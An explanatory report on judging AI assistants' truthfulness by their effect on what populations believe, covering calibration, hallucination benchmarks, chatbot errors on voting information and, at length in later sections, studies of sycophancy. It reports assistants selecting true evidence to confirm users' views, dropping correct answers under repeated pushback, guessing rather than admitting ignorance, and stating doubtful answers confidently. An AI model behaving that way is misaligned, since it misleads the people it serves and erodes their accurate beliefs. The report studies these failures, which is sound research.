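# Judging AI truthfulness by its effects on what populations believe

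## What it means to judge truthfulness by what people come to believe

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions, and many people believe the answers. People usually judge an assistant's truthfulness by how many of its answers are true, but they can also judge it by its effect on what its users believe. For a town or a profession that has used an assistant for a year, this means asking whether its members hold truer beliefs than they would have held without it, whether they know how sure to be, and whether they still have a useful range of ideas among them.

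Some researchers now treat this as a safety question. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) describe risks to humanity's "collective capacity to form accurate beliefs", which they trace to persuasion, people handing over their thinking to AI, and feedback loops between people and AI systems. They also think AI could greatly improve that capacity, though not by default. Counting true answers can't show whether AI is improving or weakening it.

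### Three things to score

When a yes-or-no question has a known answer, the simplest thing to score is the assistant's reply. The share of true replies over many questions is the assistant's *answer accuracy*, which does not account for who reads them. Most benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions developers use to compare their models, score only the answers.

A second score applies to what the user believes after reading the reply. That belief depends on the reply, but also on what the user thought beforehand, whether they accept the reply, and how sure they end up. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) argues that counting accepted and rejected answers misses much of this. A user can keep the same position but become more or less sure of it, or even move away from what the assistant said.

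The third candidate is *population belief*, the distribution of beliefs on a question across everyone in a group, including those who never use the assistant. In *Group Epistemic Value*, the philosopher Jeffrey Dunn (2021) distinguishes two ways to turn these beliefs into one score. The first scores each member's belief and then combines the scores. The second combines the beliefs into a single group view, for instance by majority vote, and scores that. Suppose a predator is nearby, and one system of warning calls convinces nine out of ten animals of this while another convinces eight. The majority is right in both cases, so the second method gives both systems the same score, although one more animal is in danger under the worse system. Dunn concludes that anyone who wants to raise the level of true belief across a community should score the members first.

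The scores still have to be added up or averaged. Dunn prefers the total because averages give odd results when groups differ in size, but for a population of fixed size both methods rank outcomes the same way.

### Goldman's veritism

Judging a source by its effect on people's beliefs is an idea from philosophy. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, had mostly studied how an individual can reach the truth. In the book *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), the American philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that it should also evaluate social practices and institutions by how much true belief they produce. Goldman called this approach *veritistic*, from the Latin for truth. Goldman's *Social Epistemology* (1999), an article drawn from the book, judges a practice by whether it improves or impairs the knowledge of "those who use it or who are affected by it". For AI assistants, "affected by it"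 includes people who have never used one but live among people who have.

Goldman measures how strongly a person believes a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from 0.40 to 0.80 is a gain if the claim is true and a loss if it is false. Good practices produce gains on average. Agreement by itself is not a gain, since a consensus that the Earth is flat would be no intellectual achievement.

According to Goldman (2009), in *Social Epistemology*, British libel law required newspapers to prove the truth of what they printed, presumably because judges wanted to keep false and damaging stories away from readers. But editors also held back true stories that they could not prove in court. Goldman expected a 2006 ruling that eased the burden to leave the public better informed on balance. So a rule that makes each printed statement more likely to be true can leave readers knowing less, and an AI assistant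 that answered only when it was certain might do the same.

The arrangement of sources also matters. Goldman cites the economist Roger Koppl, who blamed many forensic errors on each jurisdiction's reliance on a single laboratory, whose staff know that prosecutors like to hear of a match. In an experimental game modeled on this situation, Koppl and colleagues cut the error rate by two-thirds by having three senders report instead of one.

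One objection is that evaluators seem to need to know the truth already to judge whether a practice leads people to it, in which case they would not need the practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* (2001) gives two replies. Sometimes mathematics can show that a method tends towards the truth whatever the truth is. At other times, better evidence arrives later. Medieval courts, for example, gave up trial by ordeal partly because confessions and new witnesses exposed so many wrong convictions. These replies work well for questions that eventually get an answer, but less well for those that stay open, which are often the ones people most want help with.

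Goldman does not think that more true belief is always better. For example, society has good reason to keep strangers from seeing a person's medical records. Within these limits, his approach extends naturally to AI, since the abstract of his *Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2000) already lists communication technologies and their applications among the things to assess.

### Calibration and the Brier score

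*Calibration* is the match between how confident people are in their beliefs and how often those beliefs are true. Someone who feels 70% sure of each of ten claims is well calibrated if seven of them are true. If only five are true, that person is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The *Brier score* measures the error in a single probability as the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A probability of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 on a true claim and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 on a false one. Lower scores are better. A well-calibrated person who gives 70% to each of ten claims, seven of them true, averages 0.21. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every claim.

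Glenn Brier (1950) proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He wanted to stop forecasters at the US Weather Bureau from "playing the system", that is, stating something other than what they believed to get a better mark. Under the Brier score, forecasters can expect to do best by giving their honest probability. Goldman's simpler measure lacks this property when it is used to mark stated confidence. A person who is 60% sure can expect a mark of 0.52 for saying so (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but 0.60 for pretending to be certain.

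Brier also saw that calibration is not enough. In one set of ten forecasts, rain fell three times. A forecaster who said "30%" on every occasion would have been perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. On today's scale that forecaster would have scored 0.21. The real one, who varied the probabilities from one occasion to the next, scored just under 0.10. (Brier's original formula adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so the published figures are twice as large, 0.42 and 0.19.)

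### Why reliability, calibration and diversity can pull apart

Calibration is one of three properties of a population's beliefs that matter. *Reliability* is how close beliefs are to the truth, averaged over people and questions. *Epistemic diversity* is the range of distinct claims, valid answers or lines of reasoning that the group holds. An assistant can improve one of these properties while damaging another.

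Suppose a group gets 60 questions out of 100 right and feels 60% sure of each answer. After using an assistant, it gets 70 right and feels 95% sure. Its average degree of belief in the truth has risen from 0.52 to 0.68, but the group was perfectly calibrated before and is now overconfident by 25 points. Its Brier score has worsened from 0.24 to 0.27, because each of the 30 remaining errors now adds a penalty of 0.90. Whether the group is better off depends on its purpose, since a quiz team would gladly accept overconfidence in exchange for more right answers, but a hospital might not.

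People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a model and an experiment in which AI systems gave people information shaped by what those people already suspected. People grew more confident in their hypotheses but got no closer to the truth.

A group's diversity can change without changing any member's individual score. Dunn imagines two vaccine laboratories, each with ten equally knowledgeable members. In one, the members specialise in ten different areas; in the other, all ten know the same things. The average is the same, but in an ordinary sense the first laboratory knows more about vaccines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a related point by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, that a scientific community may do better if some members pursue a less promising strategy than if everyone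 pursues the best one.

Variety of opinion is valuable when a question has several valid answers or is unsettled. People don't need a range of opinions on settled facts such as the boiling point of water. Variety also helps when people will later pool their judgments, because a vote cannot cancel an error that all the voters share.

### Who asks the question

An assistant that usually answers correctly can still reduce the number of people who are right, even setting aside calibration and diversity. Suppose that 60 of 100 people hold a true belief on some question and 40 hold a false one. The assistant answers correctly 95% of the time, but only the 60 who are already right consult it, and all of them accept what it says. Three receive a wrong answer and change their minds, so 57 people end up right.

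Assistant Y answers correctly only 85% of the time, but the people who consult it are the 40 who are wrong. They too accept every answer, so 34 of them change to the true belief. With the 60 who were already right and never asked, 94 people now hold the true belief. The assistant with the more accurate answers left the population slightly worse informed than before.

When users accept everything, an assistant raises the number of people who are right only if its accuracy is higher than the share of its users who were already right. That share was 100% for X, which no assistant could beat, and zero for Y. If all 100 people had consulted each assistant, X would have left 95 of them right and Y 85, and ranking the assistants by their answers would have been correct.

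The example depends on its assumptions, and heavily on one of them. Goldman and Moshe Shaked proved that people who know how often a source is right, and who revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence), can expect to move towards the truth unless they were already certain. Suppose the 60 are only 60% sure of their true belief. A correct answer from X then takes them to 97%, and a wrong one to 7%. Three people still switch sides, but the group's average degree of belief in the truth rises from 0.60 to 0.92. If the other 40 are also only 60% sure of their false belief, X raises the average for the whole population more than Y does, to 0.71 against 0.64. Whether the two rankings disagree therefore depends on who asks, how sure they were and how much weight they give the reply.

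Real users may not weigh replies so carefully. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked for a little over a minute, on average, with assistants that argued for an assigned answer. People chose that answer 79% of the time, and the researchers found no overall evidence that assistants were more persuasive when the answer was true. If about four in five users accept an answer whether or not it is true, X leaves the population with two or three fewer correct believers and Y adds about 27, which is close to the original example.

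### Belief offloading

People who adopt an assistant's conclusions in this way may be doing what Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, call *belief offloading*, which is using an AI system to form, maintain or revise a belief. Under their definition, the person must come to hold the belief because of the system's output (uptake), then reason from it or act on it (formation), and continue to do so later and in other settings (integration). They treat all this as a matter of degree.

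Their example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to seem, and feel, like a Waitrose sort of person. Months later a friend mentions ALDI, a cheaper chain that the newcomer would have chosen after a little thought. If the newcomer had asked for a comparison of nearby shops and then decided, Guingrich and colleagues would call that delegation, because the person uses the machine for research but makes the final decision. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a related term, "epistemia", for a world where fluent answers are easier to get than justified beliefs and people start to ask what sounds right.

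None of the three conditions concerns whether a belief is true. An offloaded belief may well be correct, and on Goldman's measure it counts as much as a correct belief that someone worked out alone. But offloading changes how much a population's beliefs depend on its assistants. Guingrich and colleagues point out that most users rely on a handful of models, so an update to one of them could shift many beliefs in the same direction. Their paper is conceptual and does not estimate how often this happens.

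The rest of this report starts with an AI's answer and the tests that score it, then turns to the individual user and to what large groups of users conclude. It then covers the data that the next AI systems learn from and the public knowledge that everyone draws on. It ends with how one might measure the effect on a whole population, which depends on all of these earlier topics.

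## Tests that score individual answers, and the case for them

Scoring an assistant's answers takes much less work than finding out what its users believe. Testers only have to compare each reply with an answer they already trust. The hard parts are choosing the questions and deciding what counts as right.

### From a set of questions to a score

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether language models, the systems behind AI assistants, repeat popular misconceptions. Its 817 questions are ones that some people get wrong, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot (many people say arthritis, without good evidence). A reply counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" passed. A separate score recorded whether the reply was informative. The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.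 The largest models were generally the least truthful, probably because they had learned more of the misconceptions in their training text. Those models are long out of date. The questions have also been online for five years, so a high score today may partly reflect memorized answers.

Other tests ask for short facts. SimpleQA, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), has 4,326 questions, each with a single short answer that should not change over time. Wei's team aimed for questions that OpenAI's models of the time often got wrong. A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

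Long answers are harder to mark because one biography can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits each biography into single facts, such as a birthplace or a job, and checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time.

A model can raise that share by writing very little. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind dealt with this in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) by also setting a target number of true facts. The combined score is the harmonic mean of precision and the fraction of the target reached. Suppose the target is 64. A reply with 9 true claims out of 10 has a precision of 0.90 but reaches only 14% of the target, so it scores 0.24. A longer reply with 64 true claims out of 80 has a precision of 0.80 and reaches the whole target,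 so it scores 0.89. The longer reply also contains 16 false claims, compared with one in the short reply, and the score doesn't measure which claims a reader will remember.

### Expected calibration error

Testers can also check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They ask the model how sure it is, or work out a probability from its internal calculations, and then sort its answers into bins by confidence. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

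ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and the sum runs over all the bins. Zero is the best possible score.

Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 70% confidence and 50 with 90% confidence, and gets 40 right in each group. Its accuracy is 80% in both, so each gap is 0.10 and the ECE is 0.10. If the tester had put all 100 answers in one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both have been 80%, and the ECE would have been zero. The ECE therefore depends on the choice of bins. It also has a weakness that Brier noticed in weather forecasts. A model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer gets a perfect ECE, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone tell its good answers from its bad ones.

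### Scoring that rewards "I don't know"

Many tests can rank a careless model above a careful one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives SimpleQA results from 2025 for two of the company's models. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The older model scored slightly higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

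Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep producing *hallucinations*, or plausible falsehoods, partly because tests reward guessing. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Under right-or-wrong marking, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model gets the highest expected score by always answering.

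Some of these errors originate earlier, when a model first learns from a large body of text. No pattern links people's names to their birthdays, so the model can't work out a birthday it hasn't seen. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one would expect the model to make up at least 20% of birthdays at this stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues think the tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but may still rank it below a fair answer with made-up details. Four of the ten also use language models as graders, which may occasionally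 accept a bluff.

Their remedy is to state the cost of an error in the question. The tester chooses a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model whose chance of being right is p can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points, and the expected score works out at 4p − 3. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. (Kalai and colleagues print the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3, the figure in United Nations University's *Why AI keeps making up facts*.)

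Applied to the two OpenAI models, the rule gives these scores per 100 questions:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −201 | −56 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −651 | −212 |

The newer model scores higher once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.04 points. Neither model's instructions mentioned penalties, and either model might have declined to answer more often if they had. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold, just as some school exams tell students how many marks they lose for a wrong answer. Testers can then vary the threshold and check whether the model answers only when its chance of being right meets it.

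An assistant that declined every question would score 0, beating both models in every row but the first. Its users would learn nothing, much as readers missed the true stories that newspapers held back for fear of a libel suit. The severity of the penalty should depend on how much errors and silence harm the people who ask. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. A stated threshold, even an arbitrary one, at least lets everyone grade by the same rule.

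### When the wording hides the doubt

A threshold determines whether a model answers, but not how sure it sounds. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% internal confidence and gets 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated on these questions, with an expected calibration error of zero, but every reply reads "The answer is X". A reader who takes each reply as certain is overconfident by 30 percentage points. That reader's average Brier score is 0.30, worse than the 0.21 for someone who could see the 70%.

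DeVilling would have the model state an answer plainly above 90% confidence, qualify it between 60% and 80%, and open with its uncertainty below 60%. He blames the missing doubt on training with human ratings, since raters tend to prefer complete and confident replies. His paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't measure how often this happens. Some readers will also discount a confident tone. But the example shows that a model's good calibration score doesn't guarantee that its users will be well calibrated.

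A model can also be equally confident in two answers but easier to argue out of one of them. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compare "Paris is in France" with "Oslo is in Norway". A model might give both the same high probability but treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible too, which makes its support for the second more fragile. They measured how often a model's support for a claim stayed above a threshold when they paired the claim with other statements that the model did not reject. The average was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, but 0.71 for the uses of medicines.

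They then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among claims with similar starting probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more in 83.3% of model-subject combinations. The 12 models were fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters, so the leading assistants may behave differently. Even so, a test that records only the first reply could miss an answer that changes when the user objects.

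### Chatbots on how to vote

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported the results for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

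Accuracy varied more by chatbot than by question. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted it could have registered too late.

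Anthropic replied that the researchers had run part of the test through its API, the interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared the API and web answers and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI objected to an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response", though this seems to refer to a separate test in which NPR pressed chatbots to suggest candidates.

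The error rate also depends on what testers count as an error, so an assistant could do well on one test and badly on another. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study that counted both incomplete and outdated answers as errors, and found fault with nearly a third of answers. The States United Democracy Center instead tested whether ChatGPT and Google AI connected voters with authoritative election information, and found that they did so less than half the time (*States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*).

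### The case for judging statements

Anyone can compare the voter registration deadline a chatbot gives with the one Michigan publishes. If the date is wrong, it is clear which company's product supplied it, and the company can correct it. It would be much harder to show that chatbots had left the state's voters worse informed. Researchers would need a comparable group of voters who had not used chatbots, and would have to separate the chatbots' influence from that of news, campaigns and friends.

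*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes regulating AI systems on the basis of their individual statements. Systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a current AI system should have been able to recognise as such. Negligence is easier to establish than lying, which depends on what the speaker believed or intended. An evaluator needs to know only how likely the statement was to be false and what a competent system could have worked out. A wrong deadline would probably qualify if the right one was easy to find, but a reasonable statement that new evidence later overturned would not. The standard can become stricter as AI systems improve. Evans and colleagues suggest that institutions assess systems before release and in use.

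Judging statements also leaves regulators less to decide, because they must settle whether particular claims are true or reasonable, but not what the public ought to believe. A rule that scored companies on public belief would require someone to choose which questions matter and how confident people should be about each, including on disputed subjects. It would also give companies a reason to make their assistants more persuasive. A company judged only on its assistant's statements can let the assistant present the evidence and leave the conclusion to the user.

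Someone still has to decide which statements are false. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the bodies that do this and use them for censorship and propaganda. Those interests would have even more to gain from capturing a body that supervised beliefs directly.

Accurate answers matter more when users do little checking. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* contrasts search engines, which left people to compare documents, with chatbots, which merge the sources into one fluent reply and so make checking optional. Users are then more likely to believe an error in that reply.

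### What answer scores leave out

Tests that score individual answers usually give each question equal weight, however many people ask it and whatever they already believe. Comparing chatbots by their scores has the same problem, because the scores don't reflect how many people use each one. Suppose nine voters in ten use a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten, and the rest use one that is wrong one time in three. About 12% of the answers they receive will be wrong. If the shares are reversed, about 31% will be wrong, even though each chatbot's error rate is the same as before.

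The person asking can also affect the reply. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a project by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III, who say it is too early to draw firm conclusions about chatbots' bias or accuracy. Sometimes only the user can tell that an answer is wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe someone who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets a reply about cellphones. Their definition of an error doesn't cover this, because the mistake depends on information outside the conversation.

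An assistant can also score high while misleading users through its choice of which true things to say. For example, it could accurately describe every advantage of voting by post and never mention the deadline. The score also doesn't depend on whether users accept the answer.

Two assistants with the same error rate can also distribute their errors differently. Suppose 1,000 voters, 100 in each of ten counties, ask when registration closes, and each assistant misinforms 100 of them, so both score 90%. One assistant's errors fall at random, so about 10 voters in each county have the wrong date, and their neighbours can correct them. The other gives the wrong date to all 100 voters in one county, where nobody who relied on it can correct the others.

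Finally, a test in October can't measure what happens in later months, when people repeat an answer, post it where a future model may learn from it, or stop visiting the websites that supplied the information.

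## How true statements can lead a user to a false belief

Suppose someone who is nervous about the flu vaccine asks an assistant about it every day for a month. Each day the assistant passes on one news item, choosing a report of a bad reaction whenever there is one because the user seems to expect it. Every report is true. By the end, the user has read about twenty people who fell ill after a flu shot and almost nothing about the studies that found the vaccine safe.

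The problem is how the assistant chose the reports, so scoring each statement would miss it. A severe reaction that turns up in a random sample of news is some evidence against a vaccine. The same report is weaker evidence when it comes from a source that looks for bad reactions, because such a source would usually find one. The user can't tell from the report how the assistant chose it.

An assistant might select evidence like this because of *sycophancy*, the tendency to give responses that agree with what the user already thinks. Training on human ratings encourages this tendency because people often rate replies that agree with them highly.

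### A conversation in four steps

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of this process. They wanted to explain why some people became dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases.

The model concerns a single yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and assumes that the true answer is yes. Each round of conversation has four steps:

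1. The user states a view, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time and voices doubts the other 30%.
2. The bot privately draws *k* data points that bear on the question, such as the day's headlines.
3. The bot picks one and reports it.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

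An *impartial* bot picks a data point at random and reports it truthfully. A *sycophantic* bot makes whichever claim would most strengthen the view the user has just voiced, whether or not the claim is true. A *factual sycophant* reports whichever true data point would most strengthen that view. The parameter π (pi) is the share of rounds in which a bot behaves sycophantically; in the rest, it is impartial. None of these bots aims to persuade the user of a particular conclusion, unlike the persuasive assistants covered in a later section.

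Chandra and colleagues also compare two kinds of user. A *naive* user assumes the bot is impartial. An *informed* user knows it may be sycophantic but not how often, so they start by treating every value of π as equally likely and try to infer the true value from the replies. Both apply Bayes' rule perfectly, so the naive user's only mistake is about how the bot chooses its evidence.

### Choosing between two facts

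In the simulations, the bot chooses between two data points (k = 2), each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. If the user voices the false view, a factual sycophant can't support it when both data points favour the truth, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. In the other 64% of rounds, it can support the false view without lying. If the user voices the true view, the bot finds a supporting data point 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time.

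The user's belief is easiest to track in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each fact moves a naive user's log-odds up or down by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, so a user who starts at 50% goes to 60% or 40% after one fact. After hearing twelve more facts against the truth than for it, that user is over 99% sure of the falsehood, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

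If the bot is always sycophantic and the user's belief in the truth is p, the expected change in log-odds each round is

0.405 × [p(0.84 − 0.16) + (1 − p)(0.36 − 0.64)] = 0.405 × (0.96p − 0.28)

This is zero when p is about 0.29. Users above that level drift towards the truth on average, and users below it drift away. (The average *probability* falls only below about 14%, because near the bottom of the scale a favourable fact adds more percentage points than an unfavourable one takes away. A user at 20% goes up to 27% or down to 14%.)

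An undecided user is well above the tipping point. In the first round they have a 60% chance of hearing a fact that favours the truth, the same as with an impartial bot. But three unfavourable facts in a row lower their confidence in the truth to 23%, and from there the bot's choices tend to lower it further. In a conversation with no time limit, an undecided user has about a 15% chance of eventually becoming 99% sure of the falsehood, compared with 0.8% if the bot is impartial.

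These figures depend on the settings. With ten facts to choose from instead of two, the bot could honestly support the false view in 99.4% of rounds, and the tipping point would rise to just under 50%. A real assistant has far more than ten facts about vaccines. Less sycophancy lowers the tipping point. With two facts and π = 0.5, it falls to about 8%, and below π = 0.42 it disappears, so even a user who is almost certain of the falsehood tends to drift back toward the truth.

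### Four pairings of bot and user

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of sycophancy, from π = 0 to π = 1. All the users started undecided. The table shows how often they became 99% sure of the falsehood at some point.

| | Sycophant that can invent facts | Factual sycophant |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Rises with π, reaching 50% at π = 1 | Lower, but still rises with π |
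| Informed user | In the region of 1%; above the impartial bot's rate from π = 0.1 to 0.5, then falls | In the region of 1%; rises with π, and is above the impartial bot's rate from π = 0.2 |

The 50% rate is expected when the replies depend only on what the user says, because such replies carry no information about vaccines and the user is as likely to become convinced of one answer as of the other. Chandra and colleagues also tried a bot that invented facts at random. Naive users spiralled less often with this bot than with the sycophant at every level above zero, so the sycophant's agreement does harm beyond what its false claims do.

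The informed user is more easily misled by a sycophantic bot that never lies than by one that can invent facts. At high levels of sycophancy, a bot that can invent facts agrees so regularly that the user notices and stops believing it. A bot limited to true facts sometimes has none that support the user's view and has to contradict them, so it looks more impartial. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this kind of difference makes sycophancy harder to detect when a bot selects true facts. Preventing a chatbot from inventing facts therefore protects naive users but removes some of the clues that would have warned informed users.

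The informed users' risk is small, however. Even well-calibrated people are wrong 1% of the time when they feel 99% sure. An undecided Bayesian with correct assumptions about a source will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations. The informed users can exceed that rate at particular levels of sycophancy, but not on average across all levels. Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases matter at scale, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

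### Growing surer without getting closer

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths study a simpler bot, which takes the user's hypothesis and produces an example that would be typical if it were true. The user treats the example as a fresh observation of the world.

Suppose a user chooses which hypothesis h* to voice in proportion to their belief in it, p(h*). The bot then draws an example d with probability p(d|h*). Over all the hypotheses the user might have voiced, the chance of seeing d is

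Σ p(d|h*) p(h*)

But this is also how often the user expected to see d. When evidence arrives exactly as often as a Bayesian expects, the upward and downward revisions cancel out, so the example doesn't change the average belief. The same is true of every later round, so a population of such users makes no progress on average.

Individual users' beliefs do change, because each user hears examples that fit what they have just said, becomes more confident of it, and is then more likely to say it again. Imagine 100 users choosing between a true hypothesis and a false one, each 30% sure of the true one. After a long enough conversation, about 30 will be nearly certain of the true hypothesis and about 70 of the false one. Their average belief in the truth is still 0.30, so a survey that reported only the average would show no change, but their average Brier score has worsened from 0.49 to about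 0.70.

This result requires the examples to depend only on the user's hypothesis. A factual sycophant can select only from what is actually in the news, so its selections still reveal some of the truth. An undecided population would therefore become better informed on average, even as some of its members spiralled into false beliefs.

### The 2-4-6 experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose these sequences.

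| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, where the chatbot had instructions to praise the participant's thinking, 11.8% found the rule.

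Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 has received an example of the real rule. But the example also fits the guess, so it can't show them that the guess is too narrow. A sequence such as 14-6-40 would have shown that immediately. The random group's large fall in confidence was mostly appropriate, since seven in ten of its members had not found the rule.

Some of the comparisons are weak. Batista and Griffiths predicted that confirming sequences would lead to fewer discoveries than contradicting ones, but the difference (8.4% against 14.1%) was not statistically significant. The default and confirming chatbots also did not differ significantly on discovery or confidence. Batista and Griffiths call these two chatbots equivalent, but for discovery they allowed a margin of 11.9 percentage points either way, which is generous when one of the rates is only 5.9%. The default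 chatbot did worse than the contradicting one, but the result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.043, one-sided). The difference between the default and random chatbots was much clearer, although this comparison was exploratory.

The confidence results are stronger. The confirming and default chatbots both differed clearly from the contradicting one. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming sequences and fell by 15.8 with contradicting ones.

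About 16% of the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. This can't explain the main result, because even if all of those people had failed, the random group's discovery rate would still have been about 25%. A more important limit is that every participant used a chatbot. The experiment shows that people did worse with a default chatbot than with one giving random examples, but not whether they would have done better with no chatbot.

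### How often assistants side with the user

Whether users drift towards a falsehood in Chandra's model depends heavily on π. Chandra and colleagues cite a range of 50% to 70% as a rough guide to its real value. The range comes from *SycEval* (2025), which tested three older models, including ChatGPT-4o, on mathematical and medical questions. The overall rate was 58%, but 44 percentage points of that were changes to the correct answer, and only about 15 were changes from right to wrong. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that *SycEval* counts any change of answer as sycophancy, although a model ought to change its answer when given a good reason.

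Longer arguments produce much higher failure rates. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who would not give up a false idea, for example that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. They tested four commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Depending on the model, 25% to 51% of conversations had failed within five turns, and 65% to 97% had failed within 25. In most failures, the model came to assert the falsehood as true. In 2% to 8% of conversations, it did not give the correct answer even at the start. Few real users would argue for so long, so these figures are best read as stress-test results.

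Both tests measure whether a model abandons an answer. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) instead measure which evidence a model selects. They listed considerations for and against each choice in 30 decisions, then counted how many of each a chatbot raised. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the choice the user was already leaning towards. They also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and every model raised more supporting than opposing considerations. They found no significant trend since 2024.

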